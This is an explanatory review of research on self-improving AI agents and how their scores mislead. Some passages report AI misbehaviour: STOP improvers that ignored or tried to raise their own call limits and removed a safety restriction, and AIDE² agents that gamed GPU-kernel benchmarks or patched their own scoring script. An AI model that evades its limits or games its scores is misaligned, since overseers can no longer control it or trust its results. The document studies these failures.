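In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 5, 7 and 8, one answer is (7 − 5) × (8 + 4). Yin and colleagues used the game to study how Gödel Agent's policy changes during a run, and described two kinds of run in detail.

In one run, the starting policy asked a language model to explain its reasoning and give an answer. After six failed attempts to improve this policy, the agent replaced it with a program that tries every possibility and never calls a model. The program picks two numbers, combines them, puts the result back with the others, and repeats until one number is left. There are 12 ordered pairs and 4 operations at the first step, 6 pairs at the second and 2 at the third, so it has to check at most

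(12 × 4) × (6 × 4) × (2 × 4) = 9,216

sequences, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The agent's code also repeats the search for every ordering of the four numbers, which is unnecessary but harmless. It reached 100% accuracy.

This is a good solution, and an agent that could only adjust prompts would not have found it. It works because the game is small enough to search completely and every answer is easy to check, so the same approach would not work for reading comprehension. The 100% result is also not evidence of how to get better answers from a language model, since the final policy doesn't use one.

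Gödel Agent tried something similar on MGSM, with less promising code. At the sixth iteration of one run, the policy chose its calculation by looking for English keywords. If a problem contained "sum" or "total", it added all the numbers, and if it contained "difference" or "less", it subtracted the second number from the first. If it found no keyword, it returned zero. Few word problems can be solved this way, and many of the benchmark's questions are not in English. By the fourteenth iteration, the agent had moved to a checklist based on earlier mistakes. At the twentieth, its prompt included a meaningless request for a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

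In other runs of the Game of 24, the agent kept the language model and added simple code to check whether an expression equals 24 and uses the right numbers. Adding this check raised performance by more than 10%, and trying again with additional data raised it by more than 15%.

Yin and colleagues also compared four starting policies: Tree of Thoughts, chain of thought, a basic prompt, and prompts that deliberately asked for the wrong format. Tree of Thoughts, which other researchers published in 2023, has the model explore several lines of reasoning that branch at each step. Runs that began with a weaker policy gained more but took longer, and none did better than Tree of Thoughts. Yin and colleagues conclude that, with current models, it is hard for the agent to improve on the best existing methods. That is hard to reconcile with the run that reached 100%, unless runs rarely switched to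 exact search. They don't report how often this happened.

### Records and memory in Hyperagents

The strategies described so far are mostly ways to find a better solution to a task. Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents also wrote tools for the meta agent. The paper's two main examples are performance tracking, which records how different versions scored, and persistent memory, which keeps information for later iterations.

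Because the model's weights are fixed, the next meta agent can learn from earlier edits only by reading about them. The initial hyperagent has to work out from the raw evaluation results which changes helped. In several other systems, people built the memory in advance, as with the history in Gödel Agent and the archive in Meta Agent Search, but here the program added its own. Zhang and colleagues report that these tools help a hyperagent produce better agents and remain useful on other kinds of task.

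### The final agent in AIDE²

The agent that AIDE² accepted at step 85, AIDE₈₅, uses the most complete search strategy of any in these experiments. The initial agent, AIDE₀, always builds on the program with the highest score. Srikanth and colleagues show both agents working on the same contest problem. Nearly all of AIDE₀'s first 60 programs descend from a single draft, while AIDE₈₅ develops several lines of programs at once.

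AIDE₈₅ uses a bandit to choose among five styles of drafting a program: conservative, robust and simple, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, and tuned specialist. Each program has a style label, which its descendants inherit. In 70% of steps, the agent chooses a style with UCB1. In the other 30%, it chooses at random, favoring styles that have produced a high score. It then takes the best program with that label and asks the model to improve it.

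UCB1 fits better here than it did in STOP, because there are only five arms and a run can last for 100 steps or more. Its guarantee still does not apply, because it assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same. A style's scores tend to rise as the agent improves its best program, then level off.

To address this levelling off, the agent also takes the best program of any style every five steps and has the model improve it in a different style. If a conservative program has stopped improving, for example, the next version might be an aggressive rewrite of it. This lets the agent try a new approach without losing its progress.

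AIDE₈₅ also sends the model a short summary of the original program and the most recent attempts instead of the whole history. This eventually made the typical prompt about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench, more than 40 times shorter on the weather task, and about 50 times shorter on the other two benchmarks.

A summary can leave out useful information about failures, so the agent keeps a separate memory of errors. If at least 15% of its programs have failed, such as 3 out of 20, it includes up to three common error messages in the prompt. Below that rate, it omits the messages to save space.

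AIDE₈₅ includes a score penalty that has no effect on which program it chooses. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from choosing a program that scored well by luck, and it lowers each score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. Suppose the median is 0.70 and the penalty is half the distance. Scores of 0.90 and 0.76 become 0.80 and 0.73, so the first program still wins. The actual penalty also preserves the order of the candidates, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the test runs, it never changed the choice. They say it is unclear which parts of the agent account for its performance and which are left over from earlier rewrites. Removing the parts one at a time would help to show which ones matter.

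### Were the strategies new?

Zelikman and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4 proposed methods that researchers introduced after its training data ended in 2021. Their main example is its beam search, which resembles Tree of Thoughts. The model cannot have copied that paper, which appeared two months after the version of GPT-4 they used.

Programmers had used beam search since the 1970s, and genetic algorithms and simulated annealing are also decades old, so GPT-4 had probably seen many examples of all three in its training code. The seed improver's prompt describes the model as an expert in optimising algorithms and includes a request for something novel, so a textbook search method is a natural reply. GPT-4's beam search only partly resembles Tree of Thoughts, because it branches between complete programs, ranked with a utility function, rather than between steps in a line of reasoning.

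Zelikman and colleagues make a more modest claim in their appendix. They consider it new that a model automatically found known methods and applied them to improving scaffolds, including its own. They accept that GPT-4 did not invent the underlying algorithms, that other researchers had already applied simulated annealing to language tasks, and that breaking a problem into parts is an old idea. They add that judgements of novelty are subjective and that they do not know exactly what was in the training data. They also point out that Tree of Thoughts is itself an existing search technique applied to language models. By that standard, GPT-4 had the same kind of idea as the human researchers, though its code was often worse.

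The proposals in AIDE² three years later also drew heavily on older methods. Srikanth and colleagues list some rewrites that the outer loop rejected, with the closest known method for each. The table shows some of these rewrites, with the date of the publication that Srikanth and colleagues cite and the difference between the rewrite's grade and that of the best agent at the time.

| Rejected proposal | Closest known method | Difference in grade |
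|---|---|---|
| Separate populations that exchange members | Island genetic algorithms (1989) | −0.021 |
| Rules for when to start again | Restart policies (1993) | −0.078 |
| Majority vote on the final submission | Bagging (1996) | −0.031 at best |
| Passing scores back from descendants to ancestors | Monte Carlo tree search (2006) | −0.004 |
| Larger bonus for arms with variable scores | UCB-V, a variant of UCB1 (2009) | −0.080 |
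| Changing the exploration rate over time | Decaying epsilon-greedy (standard textbook method) | −0.006 |
| Treating frequent returns to one program as a sign of overfitting | None found | −0.004 |

The last example shown here is the only one of the ten in the full list that has no close match. Three of the differences in this table are within the noise, so those three proposals may have been as good as the agent they failed to replace.

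Some ideas did well in one system and badly in another. An adjustable exploration rate was part of STOP's ten-round improver, but the outer loop in AIDE² rejected a similar change. Gödel Agent's best policy on MGSM took a majority vote over five answers, while AIDE² tried several kinds of voting and kept none. The budget is a likely reason, because Gödel Agent was not penalized for asking five times, but in AIDE² every extra model call left less money for further search.

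The 2026 strategies differ most from those of 2023 in how they handle the practical problems of long runs. GPT-4's programs in STOP made only a few calls, so they had little need to shorten a long history or keep track of recurring errors. AIDE₈₅ does both, and Srikanth and colleagues say that the accepted rewrites mostly deal with problems familiar to people who build agents. Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote them, came out in April 2026 and was probably trained on text about many such agents, so its training date is no evidence that it discovered the solutions independently.

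AIDE₈₅ also has a working bandit, while both bandits printed in the STOP paper have serious faults. Better models are one likely reason, but the comparison is uneven. AIDE₈₅ was the result of 85 steps of testing and selection, and some other rewrites in that run were too buggy to grade. The STOP paper presents its bandits as examples of what GPT-4 proposed and does not indicate that either was selected.

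## How an improver is scored and how the score misleads

In most of these systems, a strategy survives only if the improver that uses it gets a good score. That improver must rewrite an improver in the next round, so the ideal score would measure how well it improves improvers. This definition refers to itself and never produces a number, because an improver I is good if it writes a good improver I′, which is good if it writes a good I″, and so on. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine gets its numbers from rewards in the environment. STOP substitutes the meta-utility, which is an improver's average score on ordinary tasks.

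### A recursive score

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues show how to define the ideal score without circularity. They replace improvers with maximisers, which take a utility function but no starting solution. M(u) is the solution that maximiser M finds for utility u, and ũ(M) is the average of u(M(u)) over a set of ordinary tasks. The change is mostly notational, because a programmer can turn an improver into a maximiser by storing the starting solution with the utility.

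The recursive score depends on a coin that lands heads with probability λ:

u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ,

u^λ(M) = u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

On heads, M works on the ordinary tasks, and their average score is the result. On tails, M writes a new maximiser, and the same procedure scores that one with a new toss of the coin. For λ = 0.5, the possibilities have these weights:

| Tails before the first heads | Program that works on the ordinary tasks | Weight | Maximiser calls |
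|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | The maximiser that M writes | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | The maximiser that this one writes | 12.5% | 3 |
| 3 | The next in the chain | 6.25% | 4 |

A run of k tails followed by heads has weight λ(1 − λ)^k and takes k + 1 calls. The expected number of calls is therefore the sum of (k + 1)λ(1 − λ)^k over all k, which equals 1/λ. That is 2 calls for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.1. With λ = 1, the coin always lands heads and only ordinary tasks count.

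The recursive score can rank programs differently from the meta-utility. Suppose maximiser A scores 0.7 on ordinary tasks but always writes broken maximisers, which score 0. Maximiser B scores 0.6, but every later maximiser in its chain scores 0.8. The meta-utility ranks A higher. With λ = 0.5, A's expected recursive score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and B's is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

Calculating this score would take far more computation than 1/λ suggests, because that figure omits the scoring each maximiser does during its own search. Suppose every maximiser scores six candidates before it returns a program. Each tails leads to seven more evaluations of u^λ, six for the candidates and one for the returned program, each with its own coin flip. With λ = 0.5, one evaluation leads on average to 3.5 others, and the process has only about a 50% chance of finishing. To keep the average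 below one, λ would have to be above 6/7, which gives little weight to long chains. Zelikman and colleagues assume a time limit on every program, so the process would stop, but often before producing a proper score. Their experiments use the ordinary meta-utility.

### Programs that return themselves

A run with the recursive score might reach a maximiser that returns its own source code when it works on u^λ. Programmers call such a program a quine. Self-reproduction is not necessarily a sign of success, although an excellent maximiser could return itself because it cannot find a better program.

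A perfect minimiser would also return itself. On an ordinary task, it returns the solution with the lowest score, so its own u^λ is as low as possible. When it works on u^λ, it looks for the program with the lowest u^λ, so its own code is a correct answer. A program that ignores its inputs and always prints its own source code would reproduce itself too.

The run would keep any of these programs, because only the current program selects the next one. Zelikman and colleagues point out that only the seed makes this framework favour maximising over minimising. A programmer could easily tell the programs apart by testing them on ordinary tasks, but that test would have to run outside the loop.

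### What a few tasks can guarantee

The meta-utility has a more ordinary problem as well: an improver may do well on the few tasks in the test and badly on others. Zelikman and colleagues prove a limit on this gap. Let û(I) be an improver's average score on n tasks drawn independently from some distribution, and ū(I) its expected score over the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by less than ε for every improver of at most l characters at once, where

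ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here Σ is the set of available characters, |Σ| is its size, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. All scores lie between 0 and 1. If the guarantee holds, choosing the improver with the highest û gives an expected score within 2ε of the best available.

The proof starts with a single improver I, chosen before the tasks. Its n scores are independent, so a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

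Pr(|û(I) − ū(I)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The formula for ε makes 2nε² equal to 2l ln|Σ| + 2 ln(1/δ), so the right-hand side is 2δ²|Σ|^(−2l). There are fewer than |Σ|^(l+1) programs of at most l characters. The chance that at least one of them has a gap of ε or more cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is less than

|Σ|^(l+1) × 2δ²|Σ|^(−2l) = 2δ²|Σ|^(1−l).

If Σ has at least two characters and l is at least 2, then |Σ|^(1−l) is at most ½. The total is therefore at most δ², which is at most δ.

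For a program of up to 2,000 characters, 100 possible characters, five tasks and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

ε = √((2,000 × 4.605 + 3.0) / 5) ≈ 43.

Two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so a guarantee that they differ by less than 43 is useless. Lowering this bound, ε, to 0.1 would take about 920,000 tasks.

The number is so large because the guarantee covers every string of that length, nearly all of which are gibberish that no model would write. If the guarantee covers only six candidates, written before anyone tests them, 6 replaces |Σ|^(l+1) in the proof. With five tasks, ε is then about 0.74, still too large to help. The true gap may be much smaller, since the proof uses only the range of the scores. But five tasks cannot guarantee a smaller gap, and in STOP's main experiment all five are copies of one parity task, so they provide no information about other problems.

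Zelikman and colleagues also describe scoring an improver on a new random task each time. This score is correct on average, and no improver can have been selected for doing well on a task the run has not used before. However, a score from one task is very noisy, and the run needs a large supply of tasks.

### How noise promotes worse programs

Suppose the current best agent has a true value and a measured score of 0.70. Ten rewrites each have a true value of 0.69, and their measured scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each rewrite has a 16% chance of scoring above 0.70, so the chance that at least one does is 82%. A search that keeps the highest score will usually replace the current best agent with a worse one.

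The lucky score can then cause the program to reject real improvements. If the new incumbent has a measured score of 0.71, a later rewrite with a true value of 0.70 is better than the incumbent but has only a 16% chance of beating its score. Retesting the incumbent alongside each challenger would reduce this problem. Srikanth and colleagues' published algorithm for AIDE² grades each agent once, though the grade is an average over several runs of each task.

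Srikanth and colleagues treat repeated acceptances as evidence that AIDE² sustains its improvement. Noise can produce repeated acceptances too. If the initial agent and 99 rewrites were all equally good, the agent in position k would have a 1/k chance of the highest score so far. The expected number of accepted rewrites would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The three complete runs of AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites. Many of the rewrites it tried were faulty or clearly worse, which lowers the number we should expect to be accepted by luck. Even so, the held-out benchmark results are much stronger evidence of improvement than the number of acceptances.

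Wu and colleagues' statistical method confirms a rewrite with evidence that was not used to find it, so a rewrite that scored well by luck has to score well again. The method also limits the total risk of error in a run and divides that risk among the run's decisions. For example, a user who accepts a 5% risk over 99 rewrites could allow about 0.05% for each. If errors are normally distributed, a rewrite would then need a lead of about 3.3 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single decision at 5%. With the same measured lead, it takes about four times as many tests to reach the higher threshold. Wu and colleagues tried the method in numerical and synthetic experiments, where they could measure its error rate.

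### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Better statistics do not help if the utility function is faulty. An early version of STOP's parity utility counted the predictions that matched the true labels and divided by the number of test strings. Zelikman and colleagues had not allowed for programs that returned their predictions in an array of a different shape, and one program that did so scored an accuracy of over 1000%.

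NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, can produce an accuracy of 1000% when it compares a column of 20 predictions with a row of 20 labels. It compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons instead of 20. About half of them match by chance, and 200 matches divided by 20 test strings gives 1000%. A program that guessed at random would therefore score higher than one that labelled every string correctly. An improver that returns the highest-scoring program will choose the random one automatically, without any model having to plan it.

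The utility function has to reject arrays of the wrong shape, because capping the score at 100% would still give the faulty program a perfect score.

When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls and scoring calls, most programs obeyed them at first, but programs that ignored them scored higher, so the improver selected those. The model dropped the limits from the seed's prompt and gave simplification as the reason. Even after the researchers built the limits into the object through which improvers call the model, at least one proposed improver tried to raise its own limits.

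In a separate test of 10,000 improvers from each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fewer than 1% removed a safety restriction, whether or not the prompt included a warning.

### Public and private scores

In AIDE², the research agent works from a public score, and the outer loop grades it on private data. If the agent picks a program that scored well on the public data by luck, that luck does not raise its private grade.

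The private data do not remove noise from the grade, so a worse agent can still be promoted. The data are also hidden only from the agent being tested. The outer-loop agent sees the grades of all earlier agents when it proposes a rewrite, so over 99 proposals it can adapt its rewrites to the grading tasks.

AIDE₈₅, the final agent from the main run, included a small patch that affected its own scoring. A private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the patch kept one failure from ruining the rest. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it, though a program that can make such a repair could also change its scoring in harmful ways. The repair was legitimate, but it also helped AIDE₈₅'s grade, so some of its lead on the grading tasks may come from losing fewer points to the bug.

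### Score-gaming on kernel tasks

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether their agents had become more likely to raise a score without doing useful work. They gave the agents a kind of task that the main run had not used, writing GPU kernels (small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor). Each agent saw how much faster its kernel ran in isolation than a reference version. The researchers then measured the kernel's speed inside the code for training a neural network.

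The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, with speeds averaged over three attempts. A combination counted as score-gaming if the kernel in isolation ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the reference, and then either lost more than half of that speedup during training or crashed.

| Agent | Rate of score-gaming | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (initial agent) | 55% | 21 |
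| AIDE₄₇ (accepted at step 47) | 39% | 15 |
| AIDE₈₅ (accepted at step 85) | 32% | 12 |
| AIDE_human (Weco's own agent) | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging, especially since the outer loop never measured score-gaming on these tasks. But it amounts to only nine of 38 combinations. A standard test would find that difference barely significant even if all 38 were independent, and they may not be, because a kernel that works in more than one training program may be counted more than once. AIDE₈₅ leads AIDE_human by only three combinations.

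This measure does not distinguish gaming from honest failure. A kernel may be fast in isolation but disappointing in training because it suits the size of the test input. An agent could also lower its rate by writing fewer kernels that pass the 1.02 threshold, and Srikanth and colleagues do not report how many kernels passed.

Nobody knows which rewrite caused the fall. One possible cause is an instruction that AIDE₈₅ adds to every request for code, telling the model that private data will determine the final score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another change makes the agent repeat the request if the model returns fewer than 40 characters of code. The researchers could test whether the instruction is responsible by removing it from AIDE₈₅ and repeating the kernel tasks. Private grading may also have favoured robust agents all along, since it penalises programs that do well only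 on the public data.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

AIDE² uses the same grading method throughout. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents they score. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that every species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

One reason to evolve an evaluator is that some tasks have no automatic score. For example, no program can reliably check whether a research paper is good, but there are collections of papers that people have accepted or rejected. A search can use these decisions to find a good automated reviewer, then use that reviewer to score a paper-writing agent.

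As in Hyperagents, the system keeps an archive of programs whose meta agents can edit almost everything. Each program contains both task agents, such as a paper writer, and evaluators, such as a reviewer. The search works in stretches called epochs:

```
evaluator = the initial evaluator
for each epoch:
    search for better agents, with the current evaluator scoring their work
    score new evaluators on examples with known answers
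    if a new evaluator beats the current one on those examples:
        replace the current evaluator
        erase the scores that depended on the old one
```

The evaluator stays fixed within an epoch, so all agents face the same standard. When the system replaces an evaluator, it erases the old scores so that the search doesn't compare an agent that a lenient reviewer approved with one that a strict reviewer rejected. It keeps the agents' work and scores it again only when the search returns to those agents. The system can replace an evaluator after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. On this schedule, even rescoring everything at each replacement would take at most about twice as many evaluations as the original budget.

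The examples with known answers never change, and any new standard has to pass a test on them. The current utility function plays a similar role in Schmidhuber's machine. According to *Goedel Machines*, the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change is useful as measured by the current one.

The system also guards against lucky scores. If an evaluator has been right S times and wrong F times, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. An evaluator that is right in 9 of 10 cases scores about 0.64, while one that is right in 80 of 100 scores higher, about 0.73, because it has been tested on more cases.

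The search chooses which program to edit next by pooling each program's results with those of all its descendants. This method comes from an earlier system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. If a program succeeds on 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants succeed on 28 of 40, its pooled rate is 32 out of 50, or 64%. A program that succeeds on 6 of 10 but whose descendants succeed on only 10 of 40 has a pooled rate of 32%. The pooled rate is a practical estimate of how good a program is as a starting point for improvement, which the meta-utility leaves out. The estimate becomes informative only after the program has several descendants.

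### Did evolving the evaluators help?

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search whose evaluators stay fixed. The table gives the results of the best agent each search found.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (28 software engineering tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (166 programming tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing (acceptance by four AI reviewers) | 21.8% | 40.5% |
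| Proof writing (mean grade out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The gains on the coding benchmarks are small in absolute terms: two tasks on DeepSWE (23 instead of 21) and three on Polyglot (119 instead of 116). Each figure comes from a single search, so a second pair of searches could easily reverse the gains.

On DeepSWE, the evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that read each proposed software patch and decided whether to accept it. The search also used the benchmark's own tests. Iacob and colleagues later checked the reviewers' decisions against the test results. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 81% of the failing patches, and the first two accepted all of them. The researchers acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal.

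The best coding agent appeared after three of the eleven replacements, long before the useful reviewer took over, so its higher score is hard to attribute to the reviewers' judgements. Having to write a reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and reviewer shared, or changed both. The last reviewer was better at telling passing patches from failing ones but very strict, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones.

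The paper-writing result is larger. One of the four AI reviewers came from the same evolving search, but the other three also accepted more of the new writer's papers, and their average acceptance rate rose from 26% to 44%. By the time the system had searched about as much as the fixed version, it had found a writer with a 38.8% acceptance rate across all four reviewers.

In proof writing, the evolved prover's lead depends partly on who grades the proofs. Its mean grade is 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems. But one of the three graders had evolved alongside the prover, and it gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, compared with 40% and 45% from the other two. Without that grader, the means are 4.03 for the evolved prover and 4.08 for the human-designed system. The evolved prover still beats the one from the fixed search, which scores 3.60,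 but with only 20 problems the uncertainty is large.

In a further experiment, Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed, and by the end of the run it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. The human reviewers behind the data had accepted half of the papers they reviewed. In the full system, which replaces reviewers, the final reviewer still accepted about 90% of the writer's papers, so replacing reviewers did not stop the writer from learning to satisfy them.

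The researchers also tried to correct a bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. It was 80% accurate on the human-written papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

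Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The reward treated every collected AI-written paper as one to reject, regardless of quality, and no human reviewer read any of the generated papers. The experiment therefore shows that the system can make a reviewer stricter, but not that the stricter reviewer judges AI-written papers more accurately.

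## Whether improving the improver compounds

Even a sound score at the end of a run shows only how good the final program is. People who say that self-improvement compounds may mean any of four things. For the programmer with the slow sorting function, they would be:

- Scores rise over rounds: each round's sorting functions run faster than the last.
- The improved improver works on new tasks: it also speeds up functions that played no part in its development.
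- The improved improver is better than its predecessor at improving improvers: if both rewrite the same scaffold, the new one returns a better scaffold.
- The gains per round grow: each new scaffold adds more than the one before it did.

A program can raise its scores and succeed on new tasks even if its improver never changes. AIDE² did both in its main run, in which the same agent did all the editing. Scores can also stop rising even when an improver is better than its predecessor, because there may be little left to gain.

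### The fair test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on a starting program s with a fixed budget. The new improver is better at s if

g(s, I_new) > g(s, I_old).

A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same starting program and the same budget, then scores the programs they return on held-out tasks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) sets the same conditions and counts the resources used to find and check the new improver as part of the improvement budget.

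An ordinary run cannot provide this comparison, because the program and the improver change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two programs, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B:

| | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.1, seen in the run | 0.1, not seen |
| Starting from B | 0.8, not seen | 0.8, seen in the run |

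The two improvers are equally good, but the new one looks eight times as good because the run shows a gain of 0.1 followed by a gain of 0.8. Checking that A and B have equal scores does not reveal the problem. More runs of the same kind would not help either if only one improver ever works on each program.

A test of whether an improver is better at improving improvers must use an improver as the starting program s. The programmer would have I(0) and I(1) each rewrite the same scaffold, then try the two resulting scaffolds on functions new to both. Most published tests use an ordinary task program as s, which takes less compute but measures a different ability.

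Few studies run even the less demanding test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from identical programs with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of those report some related comparison. Only four ran this test. Three more used identical starting programs but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Another seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, but the two runs soon work on different programs, so it doesn't isolate whether the later improver is better.

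### A toy calculation

In a hypothetical example, the first round gains 10 points on a scale with no maximum, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or 10n if r is 1.

| r | First three gains | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
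| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | 74.4 | 259.6 | 1,866.9 |

With r = 0.5, the score rises in every round, but the total never passes 20. With r = 1, the score rises by the same amount each round. The gains grow only if r is above 1.

Most benchmarks have a maximum score. If the score starts at 50 out of 100, steady gains of 10 reach the maximum after five rounds, and gains that start at 10 and grow by 20% each round reach it during the fourth. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that if a score starts at V₀ and cannot exceed 1, all later gains together cannot exceed 1 − V₀, so they must shrink towards zero. Shrinking gains on a percentage scale are therefore weak evidence that an improver has stopped getting better. Researchers could measure the resources needed to reach a fixed score, which can keep halving.

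The ratio r also mixes two effects. Let s₀ and I₀ be the program and improver in one round, and s₁ and I₁ those in the next. Then

r = g(s₁, I₁) / g(s₀, I₀) = [g(s₁, I₁) / g(s₁, I₀)] × [g(s₁, I₀) / g(s₀, I₀)].

The fair test measures the first bracketed factor, a, which compares the new improver with the old one on the same program. The second factor, d, compares what the old improver would gain now with what it gained before. It is often below 1 because the easy improvements come first.

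If a = 1.2 and d = 0.5 in every round, then r = 0.6. Each improver is 20% better than its predecessor, but the gains shrink, and the total approaches 25 points instead of the 20 that a fixed improver would approach. With d at 0.5, the gains would grow only if each improver were more than twice as good as the last. In the example with programs A and B, a is 1 and d is 8, so the gains grow even though the improver does not get better.

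Chen and colleagues report measured gains for a system that improves the training of models that read electrocardiograms. Its gains on seven external benchmarks over three successive rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, so r, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, was about 0.23 and then 0.13. These figures alone do not show whether the improver got worse or the remaining errors were harder to fix.

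### What STOP's rising curve measures

With GPT-4, the mean meta-utility in STOP rose through three rounds of self-improvement. Each of these improvers started from the same simple parity program and had the same limits on model calls, so Chen and colleagues count STOP among the four studies that ran a fair test. This rise is good evidence that later improvers were better at improving parity programs.

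A rise in meta-utility from round to round does not show that the later improvers were better at improving improvers, because both the rewriter and the code it rewrites change. In the first round, the seed improver I(0) rewrites itself, and in the second, I(1) rewrites itself. Suppose the meta-utility goes from 61% to 65% and then to 68%. The three-point gain in the second round may have come from I(1) being a good rewriter or from it being good code to start from, in which case I(0) might have rewritten it just as well.

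Researchers could separate these explanations by having the seed improver and a later improver each rewrite the same code, then comparing the meta-utility of the results. At the reported rate of about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round, five repetitions with each improver would take about 30,000 calls. The five original runs would have used about 45,000 over three rounds, so this test was feasible.

Results with the weaker GPT-3.5 provide some evidence that a model can start out better at a task but be worse at rewriting the improver. Zelikman and colleagues report that the seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated programs that ran out of time. Over successive rounds, GPT-4's score rose while GPT-3.5's fell.

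In some GPT-3.5 runs, the selected improver accidentally returned its starting program unchanged. Such an improver can be selected if the other candidates make the program worse. But it also returns its own code unchanged, so progress stops, and this can't be predicted from its meta-utility.

### Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the improver helps by running Hyperagents with the initial meta agent making every edit. That agent could still rewrite the task agent, and the archive worked as before. In another version, the meta agent could change but there was no archive, so each new program replaced its parent even if it was worse. The table shows median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% confidence intervals.

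| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The complete system did significantly better than either reduced version on both tasks, so letting the meta agent change helped a great deal in this set-up. But self-editing alone was not enough, because the version without an archive also failed in the typical run. Much of the system's success depends on the human-written code that keeps old programs and chooses which to edit.

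The fixed meta agent scored zero on paper review because in most runs its 100 attempts failed to fix the initial agent's badly formatted replies. It made some progress on robotics, where the starting score was 0.060, although the format problem probably held back that score too.

The experiment shows that a meta agent that changes during the run can overcome a weakness that stops the initial one. It does not show whether improvements compound, because one useful change early in the run could produce the same result as a series of improvements that each helped to find the next.

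### Improvement@k and the transfer to mathematics

For a more direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues define a measure they call improvement@k, or imp@k. It begins with a meta agent M and a task agent A. M produces up to k new task agents, working from A or from agents it has already made. The experimenters choose the best one by its validation score and calculate

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A.

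If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35. M stays fixed throughout, so imp@50 measures how well M improves task agents but not how well M improves itself.

The researchers used a task that had played no part in the earlier runs, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must predict the grade a human expert gave. The researchers tested one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robotics. They chose the one whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less weight to improvements that came many steps later.

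All the agents started at or near zero on mathematics. After 50 iterations, the initial hyperagent still had a median score of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents reached 0.630. Zhang and colleagues then transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately. The table shows imp@50 for each combination.

| | Initial task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
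| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The left-hand column is close to a fair test because both meta agents start from the same task agent and have 50 iterations. The transferred meta agent gains 0.620, while the initial one typically gains nothing. The transferred task agent helps little by itself, although the wide interval suggests that one of its five runs did well.

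Chen and colleagues did not count the Hyperagents transfer as a same-start comparison because the task agent was transferred along with the meta agent. Their census closed in October 2026, and the version of Hyperagents dated 3 November answers the objection with this table.

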